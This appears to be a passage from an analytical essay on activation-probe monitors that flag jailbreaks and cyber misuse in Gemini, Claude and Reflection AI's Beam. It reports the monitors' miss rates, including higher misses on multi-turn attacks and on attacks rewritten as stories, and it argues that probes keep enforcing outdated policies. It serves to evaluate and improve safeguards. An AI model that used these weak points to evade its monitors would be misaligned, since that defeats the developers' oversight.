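Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind mainly tested whether a request to Gemini is an attack. Security experts labelled the short attacks and the harmless questions that resemble them. The selected probe missed 8.6% of the short attacks and flagged 6.7% of those harmless questions, but only 0.7% of ordinary prompts. It missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns and 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories. For the rewritten attacks, the researchers also checked that Gemini's reply was harmful, because rewriting could have made the request harmless.

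Their choice of threshold is also a policy decision. They weighted a false alarm on ordinary traffic 25 times as heavily as one on a harmless security question, and ten times as heavily as a missed attack. Two developers who agreed on every label could therefore still block different people if they weighted these errors differently. Under these weights, security professionals get more of the false alarms than other users do.

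Anthropic's probe reads the exchange while the model writes. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, generated the probe's training data from a "constitution", a written set of rules about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For most training runs, a Claude model fine-tuned as a classifier gave each exchange a score between harmless and harmful. Training on the original yes-or-no labels instead gave similar results.

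Their tests measure how much a reply would help someone cause harm, which is closer to the harm itself than a label on the request. Language models wrote a list of criteria for each dangerous question, and a reply counted as harmful if it met at least half as many criteria as an unprotected model's answer did. At a threshold that flagged 0.1% of ordinary chats, the best probe missed roughly 1.4% of attacks in about 7,000 exchanges from people trying to defeat the safeguards. It did almost as well as a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, but flagged more harmless scientific requests.

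In the full system, called a cascade, the probe passes suspicious exchanges to that larger classifier. Cunningham and colleagues ran it on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a shadow deployment, which records verdicts without acting on them. The probe passed on about 5.5% of the traffic, and the system as a whole flagged 0.05%. Nobody reports how many of the flagged exchanges were harmful, so the 0.05% is not a false-alarm rate. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), a review of that January's research, reports that both Anthropic and Google DeepMind have deployed cascades that start with a probe.

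Reflection AI's Iris Cyber Probe, from November 2026, monitors the company's model Beam as it carries out long tasks with tools. Alfano, Stein and colleagues trained it on over a million segments of such sessions (*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, 2026). A language-model judge labelled each segment by answering a fixed set of questions about the company's cyber policy. If the judge was uncertain about an answer and the label depended on it, the segment was excluded from training and testing. McKenzie and colleagues also removed conversations that GPT-4o rated ambiguous. The published accuracy of both probes therefore excludes many of the cases whose labels are most likely to change with the policy.

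With a threshold set to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions, Iris detected 93.1% of harmful segments, while the language model Kimi K3, which read the text, detected 72.7%. Iris flagged 0.56% of harmless coding sessions from an outside dataset. At a stricter setting, Iris detected 65% of harmful segments and GLM-5.3 Flash, another text monitor, detected 37%, with each flagging about 1.6% of harmless segments.

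Part of this lead comes from Iris having learned to predict one judge. It was trained on more than a million of that judge's decisions, while the text monitors had only a description of the policy and one call per segment. On separate benchmarks of short requests, where the judge didn't supply the labels, Iris detected 79% of harmful requests and flagged 5.7% of harmless ones, while Kimi K3 detected 76% and flagged 2.9%. Iris's lead disappeared on these benchmarks, but the change of labels may not be the only reason, because short requests also differ from the sessions Iris was trained on.

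In sessions that contained some harm, Iris flagged 21% of the segments the judge had labelled harmless, compared with 0.8% in entirely harmless sessions. When Alfano and colleagues read these flagged segments, many seemed harmful. The probe may have detected harm that the judge missed, as a model can when the errors in its training labels are irregular. It may also have continued flagging segments after an earlier harmful step, since it keeps a memory of the session. The researchers give no count, and they would need independent labels to distinguish between these explanations.

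### When matching the policy is the aim

A developer can reasonably reply that a monitor doesn't need to interpret rules or share the model's concept of harm. It only needs to agree, on real traffic, with labels that follow the developer's written policy. I think this is a good defence, because users and regulators can examine a written policy and object to it, which they can't do with a direction in a model's activations. And if the policy never changes, it doesn't matter that the probe doesn't respond to the rule itself.

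The defence is weaker for requests that the policy doesn't settle. The monitor still depends on whose judgments the labels reflect and on what the text reveals about the user. The defence is weakest when the model or the policy changes, and a new policy is harder to handle than a new model.

When the model changes, the old probe may no longer fit, but the developer can run the same labelled text through the new model and retrain the probe. Alfano and colleagues already use other models' sessions by passing the recorded text through Beam. Sadhu and colleagues found that refitting their probe with ten pairs after fine-tuning kept its AUROC within 0.007 of the original. However, the new model may be capable of kinds of harm that the old examples don't cover.

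When the policy changes, the probe keeps applying the old one until the developer replaces the outdated labels and retrains it. The activations can be reused. Accuracy on the old test set won't reveal the problem, because that test set also follows the old policy. The developer might need only a few new labels. McKenzie and colleagues improved their probe with only 32 examples from the setting where it would be used. But those examples followed the same definition of "high-stakes" as before, so it is unclear how many a new definition would need.

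A cascade doesn't fully solve this, even if its second stage is a language model that can follow a new policy. Suppose a developer bans a new kind of request, and the old probe sends only 5% of those requests to the second stage. Even a perfect second stage would catch only that 5%, because the rest never reach it.

Relaxing a policy causes the opposite problem. Anthropic's system combines the two scores for exchanges that reach the second stage:

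final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Suppose the developer starts allowing a kind of exchange it used to block, but updates only the classifier, which now scores such exchanges −2. If the old probe still scores them +4, the final score is 2.2 − 0.9 = 1.3. With a threshold at zero, the system would still block them. Google's version treats a high enough probe score as an attack without any further check, so it would also keep applying the old policy.

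Alfano and colleagues leave probes that accept a policy at the time of use to future work. Until those exist, updating a monitor means relabelling its training data, and the model that does the relabelling can be rule-blind too. Llama-3.1-8B scored at chance on the crossed benchmark when it answered in one token, so a judge that answers the same way could be given the new policy and still produce much the same labels as before. Reflection AI's judge answers a series of policy questions, which is closer to the step-by-step reasoning that succeeded. A developer can easily check a judge by reversing one clause of the policy, relabelling the cases it governs, and counting how many labels change. If few do, retraining the probe on the new labels will teach it the old policy again.
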